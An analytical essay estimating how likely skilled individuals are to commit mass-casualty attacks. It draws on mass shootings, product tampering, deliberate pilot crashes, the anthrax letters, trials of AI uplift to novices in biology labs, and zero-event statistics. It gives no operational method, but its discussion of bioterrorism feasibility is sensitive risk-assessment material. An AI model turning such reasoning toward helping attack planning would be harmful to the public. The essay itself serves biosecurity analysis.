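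Of the 20 attackers that Schildkraut and colleagues list for 2025, seven died after police shot them and five killed themselves. The threat of prison or death can hardly have deterred these men, but it may have deterred others. A study of attackers cannot include those people, because they never attacked anyone.

### Imitation

The best-known study of contagion is *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015). The researchers used an epidemic model in which each attack raises the chance of another, with the effect fading over time. They fitted it to dated lists of American attacks, and it explained the timing of mass killings with guns better than a model without imitation. Each of these killings appeared to inspire at least 0.3 more on average, and the raised risk lasted about 13 days. The figure for school shootings was 0.22.

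If every attack inspires 0.3 others on average, one original attack leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 attacks, including the original. About three attacks in ten would then be imitations. At an average of 1.0, the chain would not reliably die out.

Towers and colleagues found no contagion in shootings that hit at least three people but killed fewer than four. They suggest that such shootings are too common to get national coverage. This explanation fits the idea that news reports spread contagion, but they did not measure coverage directly. King and Jacobson (2017) analysed mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2016 and concluded that their timing was largely random.

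More recent cases are weak evidence on whether shooters imitate one another. The Violence Project's last 25 shootings, from March 2021 to August 2025, have 24 gaps between them, averaging 66 days. If attacks came at random at a constant rate, about four of those gaps would be 13 days or shorter. Seven were, but chance would produce seven or more about one time in eight. A short gap also doesn't necessarily mean imitation. In January 2023 a gunman killed seven people in Half Moon Bay, California, two days after the massacre in Monterey Park, but he was a farm worker who attacked people he knew from work.

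Imitation can also take much longer than 13 days. The Violence Project found that 26 per cent of mass shooters had shown an interest in past attacks, and people still study the Columbine murders more than 25 years later. A study of short-term clustering would miss this kind of influence. But someone who has already decided to kill may read about earlier attacks for ideas, in which case they affect only his method.

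### Why are easy attacks so rare?

Many ways of killing strangers need no special skill, but hardly anyone uses them. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, and returned the bottles to shops around Chicago. Seven people died. Police never charged anyone with the murders, though James Lewis went to prison for demanding a million dollars from the manufacturer to stop the killings. People across the country saw that one person could kill at random, frighten millions and get away with it.

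Imitators appeared at once. The Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering over the following month and considered about 36 of them genuine. Yet very few people died in later poisonings of this kind, and the best-known imitators had private motives. In 1986 Stella Nickell of Washington state killed her husband for insurance money with poisoned painkillers. She put other poisoned bottles in shops so that his death would look random, and one of them killed a stranger. In 1991 Joseph Meling, also of Washington, poisoned his wife for much the same reason and left poisoned bottles in shops as a cover. His wife survived, but two strangers died.

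Policing plausibly explains why such crimes are rare among groups that recruit members and people who try to buy explosives, since they may end up talking to an undercover agent. It is a weaker explanation for people who act alone with household means, because they give the police almost nothing to notice. The Tylenol poisoner succeeded, and nobody has caught him in more than forty years. Manufacturers introduced sealed packaging, which makes tampering harder, but Nickell and Meling both killed people after that.

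Incompetence is a good explanation for why complicated attacks are rare. Aum failed with biological weapons, and the Columbine killers' bombs did not go off, although their guns worked. But if incompetence also explained why simple attacks are rare, we would expect many failed ones. Some would go unnoticed, but poisoned medicine tends to leave evidence. In a month when people across the country were checking their medicine cabinets, the authorities found only dozens of genuine cases.

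Attackers also tend to use methods they have heard of. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Over the next sixteen months other attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. Hundreds of millions of people could already drive, so the new factor was the example. A method's past record can therefore badly understate how many people would use it once somebody shows them how. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain why attacks are rare either, because vehicle attacks are now widely known and nearly all drivers still never attempt one.

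Limited aims also explain some of the restraint. The Irish Republican Army had explosives and willing members for decades, but it often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off, because mass slaughter would have reduced its support. Individuals can have narrow targets too. Someone who wants revenge on an employer gains nothing by poisoning strangers. According to CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026), 55 per cent of mass public shooters had a direct connection to the place they attacked.

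The remaining explanation is that very few people want to kill strangers at random. The aftermath of the Tylenol murders is good evidence for this. For a few weeks the method was famous, cheap and apparently safe for the killer, and most medicine bottles still had no seals. If 36 different people committed the 36 genuine tamperings, they were about one in 6.4 million Americans. If the tamperings had continued at that pace for a year, the figure would have been one in 540,000, far above the rate for mass shootings. But the wave faded within months, and most of those 36 people killed nobody.

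## Whether the people who could are the people who would

Almost any adult could commit a mass shooting or tamper with a bottle of pills, so the rate among all adults applies to those crimes. Very few people could start an epidemic or build a nuclear weapon, and most of them have spent years in universities and laboratories. If they are more or less willing to kill than other adults, the general rate misstates the danger they pose.

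In his January 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a PhD, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, who would risk all that for no benefit. A disturbed loner may want to kill, but he can attack a school far more easily than cause an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* likewise notes that motivated people rarely have the expertise and resources for a lethal biological attack. It quotes David Manheim, founder of a group that works on long-term survival, who says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it and "they're busy".

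In Amodei's argument, long training selects for self-control, because people who can't plan ahead or work with others tend to drop out before they learn anything dangerous. A career also gives people something to lose. Self-control probably lasts, but a person can lose a career suddenly and still have the skills.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 have the skill to cause a catastrophe alone. Each year 100 adults become willing to cause one, an average of one in a million. The danger depends on how many of the 100 also have the skill.

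| Willingness of skilled people, compared with the average | Willing and skilled people per year | Average wait | Increase in hazard if everyone had the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| The same | 0.01 | 100 years | 10,000-fold |
| 10 times higher | 0.1 | 10 years | 1,000-fold |

Skilled people make up only one adult in 10,000, so a survey of the public or a count of ordinary attacks would give nearly the same result in all three cases. Applying the average of one in a million to skilled people would give an expected catastrophe every 100 years, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in one direction or 10 in the other.

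The ratio between the two groups' rates is more useful than a correlation coefficient. The coefficient can range from −1 to 1, and in the first case it is about −0.00001. Because skill and willingness are both so rare, it could hardly be lower even if no skilled person ever became willing.

If everyone acquired the skill, all three countries would have 100 willing and able people a year. The country with the most trustworthy experts would see the largest increase, because it had been relying on them the most. In an earlier example, adding 27,000 reluctant newcomers to 3,000 capable people barely raised the total hazard, but here the newcomers are more willing than those who already had the skill.

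### Airline pilots

To test whether skilled people are safer, we need a group who already have the means to kill many people, such as airline pilots. They train for years, hold jobs they value and have regular medical examinations, and any of them could kill more than a hundred people within minutes.

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old Germanwings co-pilot, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Lubitz had interrupted his training in 2008 because of depression. French investigators found that he had seen several doctors in the months before the crash, and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before it, but nobody told the airline. The investigators thought he probably kept quiet partly because he feared losing his right to fly. Having a lot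 to lose did not stop him, and it gave him a reason to hide his illness from the people who could have grounded him.

Official investigations attributed two other crashes between 1990 and 2019 to deliberate acts by a pilot, one in Morocco in 1994 and one in Namibia in 2013. Two more are disputed. American investigators blamed the co-pilot's control inputs for the 1999 EgyptAir crash, but Egypt rejected that finding. American investigators also believed a pilot had deliberately crashed a SilkAir plane in 1997, but the Indonesian inquiry reached no conclusion. Nobody knows why Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014.

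CAE, a company that trains pilots, estimated that the world had about 290,000 airline pilots in 2017. There were fewer in 1990, so we assume an average of 200,000 over the thirty years, which gives 6 million pilot-years.

| Crashes counted as deliberate | Number | Yearly chance per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed findings only | 3 | 1 in 2 million |
| With the two disputed cases | 5 | 1 in 1.2 million |
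| With flight 370 as well | 6 | 1 in 1 million |

Even the lowest of these rates is about 30 times the rate at which American adults commit mass shootings. With only three cases the estimate is very uncertain, but the bottom of the 95 per cent range, about 1 in 10 million, is still six times the rate for shooters. So people with long training and much to lose can be more likely to commit one kind of mass killing than the general public is to commit another.

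This does not mean that pilots are unusually murderous. Most of these crashes look like suicides in which the pilot disregarded the passengers' lives, and a suicidal office worker is not in control of a plane full of people. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots kill themselves at a rate of 4.5 per 100,000 a year, roughly half the world average. Over 6 million pilot-years that would be 270 suicides, and only 1 or 2 per cent of these pilots would have killed themselves by crashing an airliner.

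The pilots' rate is close to Sotos's figure for biologists, one in a million a year, but we can't simply apply it to them. Crashing a plane requires no preparation, so a mood that lasts ten minutes may be enough, while someone preparing a biological attack would have to stay willing for months. An epidemic is also an unlikely way to commit suicide, and it could kill the attacker's own family. These differences suggest a lower rate for biologists. Differences in oversight suggest a higher one, because airlines watch their pilots more closely than most universities watch their staff, and a second pilot can sometimes intervene. In 1982 the crew of a Japan Airlines flight struggled with a captain who was forcing the plane down near Tokyo, and most of the people on board survived.

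### Kaczynski and Ivins

Amodei says capable people who want to kill exist, but are rare enough to become huge stories. His main examples are Ted Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins.

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley. He resigned in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI caught him only after newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas in it.

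Ted Kaczynski fits the claim that a career restrains people, because he had given his up nine years before his first bomb. He fits the claim about self-control much less well. Discipline can keep a person from wanting to kill, but it also makes someone who does want to kill more dangerous. Mathematics taught Kaczynski nothing about explosives, and more than seven years passed before one of his bombs killed anyone, but he was patient enough to keep trying and careful enough to avoid capture.

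Ivins still had his career as a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, whom the government later paid $5.8 million. They then turned to Ivins, who killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, though a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

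Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and hoped that an attack would revive it. If they were right, his career gave him his motive, when it should have restrained him. That motive would also have limited the harm he wanted to do. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

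Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* named these letters as the only large-scale misuse of their field so far. If 10,000 people a year (an illustrative number) had worked with comparable agents over the past fifty years, one attack would give a yearly rate of 1 in 500,000 per person. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 90,000. That range is too wide to show whether such scientists are safer than other people, and the one case involved an agent that was not contagious.

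### Engineers among violent extremists

However, the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were three to four times as common among the members of violent Islamist groups they studied as their share of graduates would predict. For a 2009 article, they collected the biographies of 404 members, mostly in the Muslim world. They could identify the university subject of 178, and 78 of those, or 44 per cent, had studied engineering.

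Gambetta and Hertog think the engineers' circumstances and outlook together explain their presence in the groups better than recruitment for technical skills does. Many had trained for prestigious careers in countries whose economies then had no suitable jobs for them, and engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers. The part about circumstances reverses Amodei's point about careers, because someone who has worked for years towards a career and been denied it may have more of a grievance than someone who never expected one.

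Amodei anticipates this kind of evidence. He accepts that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but argues that when an attack takes a lot of skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are the least likely to try. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people and one skilled person attempt a difficult attack. The skilled person has a one in two chance of success, and each unskilled person has a one in 10,000 chance. On average, the skilled person will account for 0.5 successes and the others combined for 0.1, so five out of six successful attackers will be skilled.

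His argument is sound for successful attackers, but it explains less about the engineers, because Gambetta and Hertog counted members of groups, who can be useful without much skill. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has argued that groups with plenty of volunteers might still choose the best educated. That would explain why many members are graduates, but not why so many of those graduates are engineers.

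The finding also depends on the ideology, since engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups. So we shouldn't expect a fixed relationship between skill and the wish to kill, and a new ideology could appeal to biologists as this one appealed to engineers. But a three- or fourfold increase would matter much less than the hundredfold differences in the two-group example, and very few engineers ever join any violent group.

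### A chain of steps

The ability to cause a catastrophe is a matter of degree, though we have so far treated it as all or nothing, and an attack can fail at many points. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a simple model to ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from many weak actors or a few strong ones. The subtitle lists biohackers (people who do biology outside institutions), disgruntled postdocs and bad governments.

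In the model, an actor who intends harm must pass through a series of steps before a biological event happens, which Montague (2023) describes as running from concept through deployment to consequences. The actor's chance of passing each step rises with their power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors and close to one for strong ones, with a steep rise in between. Power follows a power law, with many weak actors and very few extremely strong ones.

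In a simplified case, suppose 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance of passing any step, while 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the expected number who finish in each group is N × pᵏ, where N is the size of the group, p is the chance of passing one step and k is the number of steps.

| Number of steps | Strong actors who finish | Weak actors who finish |
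|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.06 |

There are 1,000 times as many weak actors as strong ones, but a strong actor is three times as likely to pass each step. Six steps reduce the weak group's advantage by a factor of 729 and seven by 2,187, so the strong group overtakes the weak one at the seventh step. *Who Should We Fear More* finds a similar pattern in its full model, where the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor even though weak ones are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

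The two-group version assumes that everyone in both groups intends harm. If strong actors were 100 times less likely to intend it, as in the most reassuring case in the first example, we would divide their column by 100. Weak actors would then be the more likely source for any chain of up to ten steps. A negative correlation between ability and motive therefore reduces the total danger, but people with little skill account for a larger share of what remains.

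A single very hard step can change this. If the three-step chain gains a fourth step that half of the strong actors can pass but only one in a million weak actors can, the expected number of weak actors who finish drops from 270 to 0.0003, while the number of strong actors who finish falls only by half. Montague reports that Sandberg and Nelson recognised this, saying that one step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion about which actors to fear.

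Nelson has since warned against paying too much attention to individuals. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". The model supports this view while the chain is long or contains a hard step.

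### Whether AI help gives novices the skill

Amodei thinks AI will break the correlation between ability and motive. A highly capable AI available to everyone could guide a disturbed loner through the work step by step, over many weeks, until he could do what only a PhD virologist can do now. In the two-group example, even if AI gave the skill to only one unskilled adult in a hundred, there would be a million new capable people, and on average one of them a year would be willing.

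AI that makes experts better can increase the damage a malicious expert does, but it doesn't change the correlation between ability and restraint. AI can break that correlation only by helping people who could not otherwise have done the work, which researchers call novice uplift.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than novices using them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on one virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices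 with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

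The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four with AI did (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed beforehand had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

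With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the trial, they estimate that AI makes success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

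The same statistical analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three central tasks by only about 1.3. If the tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of passing each one by 1.4, the combined gain would be about 2.7 for three tasks and almost 30 for ten. One likely reason the estimated gain was smaller is that the tasks are not independent, because a person who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at the next.

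The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, did not have to hide anything, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The results therefore do not measure how many novices could complete the whole project in secret.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why people failed. If they lacked manual skill, a more capable chatbot may not help much. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn biology as apprentices do, by watching a practitioner and failing repeatedly. She argues that written instructions have existed for decades and that access to them has not been the main obstacle.

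Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience.

The trial gives some support to both sides. Fifty-five per cent of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, a skill thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few completed all three central tasks.

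*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, found that bad advice explained part of the failure. The mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at handling badly written questions. This weakens the trial as evidence about current AI. But correcting the advice shows only that novices would start with a better plan, and some would still fail to carry it out in the lab. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

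AI companies report larger effects. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A doubling is within the range Hong and colleagues found for a typical task, and a tripling is just outside it. He also thinks models are nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. In 2026 Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview described tests in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those without scored 0.37, though no plan was fully workable. This is evidence that AI helps experts write plans, which is very different from a novice succeeding in a laboratory.

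### Whether an attacker would have the patience

Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that even if AI made novices capable of a biological attack, the people who want to kill might not attempt one. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience, even with an AI guiding them.

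He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used AI to help with other kinds of attack, as the Palm Springs bomber apparently did. Ideological terrorists can be extremely patient. Future biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some people a motive they lack now. He would bet against an attack coming as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk across millions of people over a few years is serious.

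Amodei also notes that mass murderers follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, without any new technology to explain the change. This supports both sides of his argument, because a method that nobody finds attractive can stay unused for decades, as the rarity of random poisonings suggests, but one famous attack could make it popular.

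Some lone attackers also have the patience for a long project. Anders Breivik, who had no university degree, spent nearly three months on a rented Norwegian farm preparing a bomb before he killed 77 people in July 2011. Three of the four hijackers who flew the planes on 11 September 2001 learned to fly only after they had joined al-Qaeda, so people who already have a motive can acquire the skill even without AI. But Breivik and the hijackers chose methods that others had already shown to work, and none of them had to do anything as difficult as creating an epidemic.

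A person who wishes to kill as many people as possible must also persist and succeed. Amodei overlooks this when he writes that the wish "only has to materialize once". Four or five American adults a year commit a mass shooting. Suppose all of them wanted as many deaths as possible, which is surely too high, and that AI made a biological attack feasible for each. If one in a hundred had the patience and one attempt in ten worked, the United States would have one such attack about every 220 years. If AI shortened the work from months to a weekend, so that patience no longer mattered, there would be one about every two years.

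## What years without a catastrophe can prove

No individual or small group has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that Bostrom describes. That is certain, while estimates of skill, patience and willingness are not. If the total hazard were very high, somebody would probably have caused such a catastrophe by now, so the record puts a loose upper limit on the hazard.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) show in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n patients without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can't rule out that it affects 3 per cent of patients.

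The rule follows from the survival formula. If the total hazard is h a year, the chance of T years without an event is e^(−hT). This chance is 5 per cent when hT is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any hazard above 3/T would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 3/T the 95 per cent upper bound.

Twenty years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of 0.15 acts a year on the total hazard, whether ten people or ten million were capable of the act. If the capable population then grows tenfold and each person's yearly chance of acting, p, stays the same, the bound rises to 1.5 acts a year. A rate that high would mean a 78 per cent chance of at least one act in the next year. A clean record from when few people were capable is therefore very weak evidence of safety once many are.

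If N capable people go T years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on p is 3/(NT). For 3,000 people over twenty years, or 60,000 person-years, p could be as high as 1 in 20,000. Sotos's guess of one in a million is far lower. At that rate, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be 94 per cent, so twenty such years are little evidence about it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million person-years without a catastrophe, or a thousand years with 3,000 capable people.

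His largest group is easier to test. If all 180,000 authors had been able to end civilisation since the end of 2015, they would have accumulated about 2 million person-years by now, and the chance of no catastrophe would be about 14 per cent. This is mild evidence against combining his highest N with his p, but we can't tell from it which of the two is too high.

Years without a catastrophe count only once somebody is able to cause one. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which puts an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 a year on the natural rate of extinction, but nearly all of those years came before any technology that could end civilisation. If nobody can yet commit a particular act, N is zero and the record puts no limit on p.

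White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, shows that projecting a record of zero can produce a badly wrong forecast. By 1864 nobody had assassinated an American president, so a forecast based only on that record would have predicted no assassinations in the next forty years, but there were three. The rule of three would have done better, because 75 years without an assassination allow for a rate as high as 0.04 a year, or 1.6 in forty years. A forecaster in 1902 who projected the previous forty years forward would have predicted too many. White puts that forecast at five assassinations in the twentieth century, when there was one.

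### What a prior adds

The bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, which is usually well above the most likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. A better estimate requires a prior, which is the probability we would give each possible rate before looking at the record.

Suppose the total hazard is either 0.1 a year or 0.001 a year, and we start by thinking these equally likely. Twenty clean years have a 13.5 per cent chance under the high hazard and a 98 per cent chance under the low one. The probability of the high hazard is then:

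0.5 × 0.135 / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.12

The table repeats the calculation for people who start with other views. The last column assumes that N has just grown tenfold, which makes the two possible hazards 1 and 0.01 a year.

| Probability of the high hazard at the start | After 20 clean years | Chance of an act in the next year, with ten times as many capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
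| 50% | 12% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 55% | 35% |

The years without a catastrophe cut everyone's odds on the high hazard by a factor of about seven, but people whose initial estimates were far apart still disagree a great deal. All three estimates in the last column are well below the 78 per cent that comes from treating the upper bound as the true hazard. Even so, for the person who initially gave the high hazard a 50 per cent probability, the tenfold growth in N raises the chance of an act next year from 1.2 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

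Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, find that supposedly neutral priors give different results when there are no events, so they recommend using what is already known about similar cases. In one of their examples, an old contrast agent, a substance that makes X-rays easier to read, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. With a prior centred on the old rate, the upper bound is 0.11 per cent. For malicious acts, the closest comparisons are the rates of acts such as mass shootings or deliberate plane crashes. Those two rates differ by a factor of about 30, and neither act is very similar to an attack on civilisation.

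Winkler and colleagues also argue that a deliberately high estimate can be less cautious than it looks. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the rule of three's high estimate of the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 per cent. Their best estimate of that chance was 5.3 per cent, so the "conservative" figure would have made the disorder look less likely.

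Sotos's argument that one more dangerous actor hardly matters can mislead in the same way, because overestimating the existing hazard makes any new danger look small.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

If somebody had killed everyone in 1990, nobody would be here to count the years since. Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes us systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

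Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the problem for cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), and tried to avoid it by using the date when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because life on later planets would rarely have time to develop. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that these disasters must be rare.

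Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this detour is unnecessary because survival is itself good evidence of safety. He examines an example from Ćirković and colleagues in which a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period and life has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will tend to find eruptions in only about one in eleven past periods, because histories with more eruptions usually leave no survivors. They would therefore seem to underestimate the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

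Suppose survivors find exactly one eruption in eleven periods, and the true rate is either one in two or one in eleven. Given that life survived, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But life is about 280 times as likely to last eleven periods at the lower rate, so the evidence overall favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Thomas says the worry about underestimation comes from considering only the 4 to 1 ratio.

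He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would exist whether or not life here had ended. She could have found a dead planet but found a living one, so she reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows everything she knows about the Earth has essentially the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for the human to conclude otherwise. The human might object that humans exist only because the eruptions spared them. Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and Thomas expects this part of his argument to be controversial.

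The dispute matters much less for catastrophes that leave survivors. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Even if we weight each possible history by the share of people left to observe it, a history with a catastrophe of that size keeps 85 per cent of its weight, so we can treat the absence of one from our past almost as ordinary evidence.

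We can also learn something about attempts to kill everyone from smaller attacks. If nine in ten such attempts failed but still killed a million people each, we would expect about nine visible disasters for every extinction. We have seen none, which is some evidence that such attempts are rare. This reasoning doesn't apply to an act that would either kill everyone or do nothing noticeable.

### Luck or competence since 1945

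People argue most about the clean record on nuclear weapons. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020) describes two reactions to it. Some people, including Shlegeris, conclude from reckless decisions and near misses that humans probably can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so humans must be good at handling such technology. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, says the issue mostly comes up because the first group tends to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent and the second at 1 to 10 per cent.

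By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear use are consistent with an annual risk of up to 3.7 per cent. At that rate, nuclear use would be more likely than not within two decades. We therefore can't tell from the length of the record alone how much of it is due to competence and how much to luck.

Shlegeris concedes that he would have lost money in 1945 by betting on nuclear war. But he might have given a 30 per cent chance to no weapons being fired, and he doesn't consider it a serious error when something with that probability happens. He thinks he would have won bets that governments would behave recklessly, for example by building a doomsday machine. He suspects the optimists would have given such behaviour a 5 per cent chance, compared with his own 30.

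We can score these bets with Bayes' rule. If an optimist had given a 90 per cent chance to no nuclear use, the outcome would favour the optimist over Shlegeris by 3 to 1. A reckless act that he gave a 30 per cent chance and the optimist gave 5 per cent would favour him by 6 to 1 if it happened. But these scores are for different predictions, so someone could win every bet on recklessness and still be wrong about how often it leads to disaster, which is what the optimists in his essay say we actually care about.

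In the comments on Shlegeris's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah makes the best case for the optimists. He infers from the lack of very bad failures that something probably prevents them, even if nobody can say what it is. David Manheim objects that the bets on behaviour would have been less one-sided than Shlegeris claims, because a yearly bet that governments would do nothing to reduce the risk would have won in many years but not all. Governments agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, inspectors kept several countries from building them, and South Africa and several former Soviet republics gave theirs up. Donald Hobson suggests that some of the apparent recklessness was for show, because deterrence requires a country to look ready to fire even when it badly wants not to.

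On the other side, the commenter Vaniver compares competence to skill at poker. Winning last week's game doesn't make someone a good player. Likewise, humans are good at coordination only if something about them makes future success likely too. Another commenter, ryan_b, thinks groups coordinate well when they are new and get worse with age, and mentions cheating scandals among America's nuclear forces. If that is right, a good record from the early decades could make the later ones look safer than they are.

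Rafael Harth argues that the selection effect greatly weakens the evidence from years without nuclear war, because worlds that had a nuclear war contain fewer observers. Shlegeris answers that a nuclear war could easily have left survivors, so he still has to count the absence of one against his view. Shah points out that no man-made disaster has killed even 10 per cent of humanity, and that the selection effect for a disaster of that size is small.

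Lukas Finnveden uses an example to show how much the inference from survival depends on the theory of observers. Suppose humans are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone survives, a 20 per cent chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. If they are incompetent, the chances of everyone surviving and everyone dying are swapped. If we then learn that everyone has survived, an ordinary calculation raises the probability of competence from 50 to 87.5 per cent. The self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for worlds with more people, gives the same result.

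Under a rival theory, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If that group includes only people alive this year, the probability of competence rises to just 52 per cent. If it includes everyone who has ever lived, the probability moves back towards 87.5 per cent. Finnveden sees this dependence on an arbitrary group as a reason to distrust the self-sampling assumption.

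### Counting near misses

In 1835 Richard Lawrence aimed two pistols at President Andrew Jackson, and both misfired. A forecaster in 1864 who counted only murdered presidents would have counted none and missed this warning. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, also treats near misses as evidence. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails. If the coin had landed flat right away every time, we could suspect that it was weighted towards tails. But during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, it stood on its edge before it fell. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

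If we take Kennedy's lower figure and assume there was no danger in any other year, the average hazard since 1945 is about 0.4 per cent a year. This is far above zero but only about a ninth of the rule-of-three bound. The estimate depends almost entirely on Kennedy's impression of a single crisis, and he may have put the risk too high or too low.

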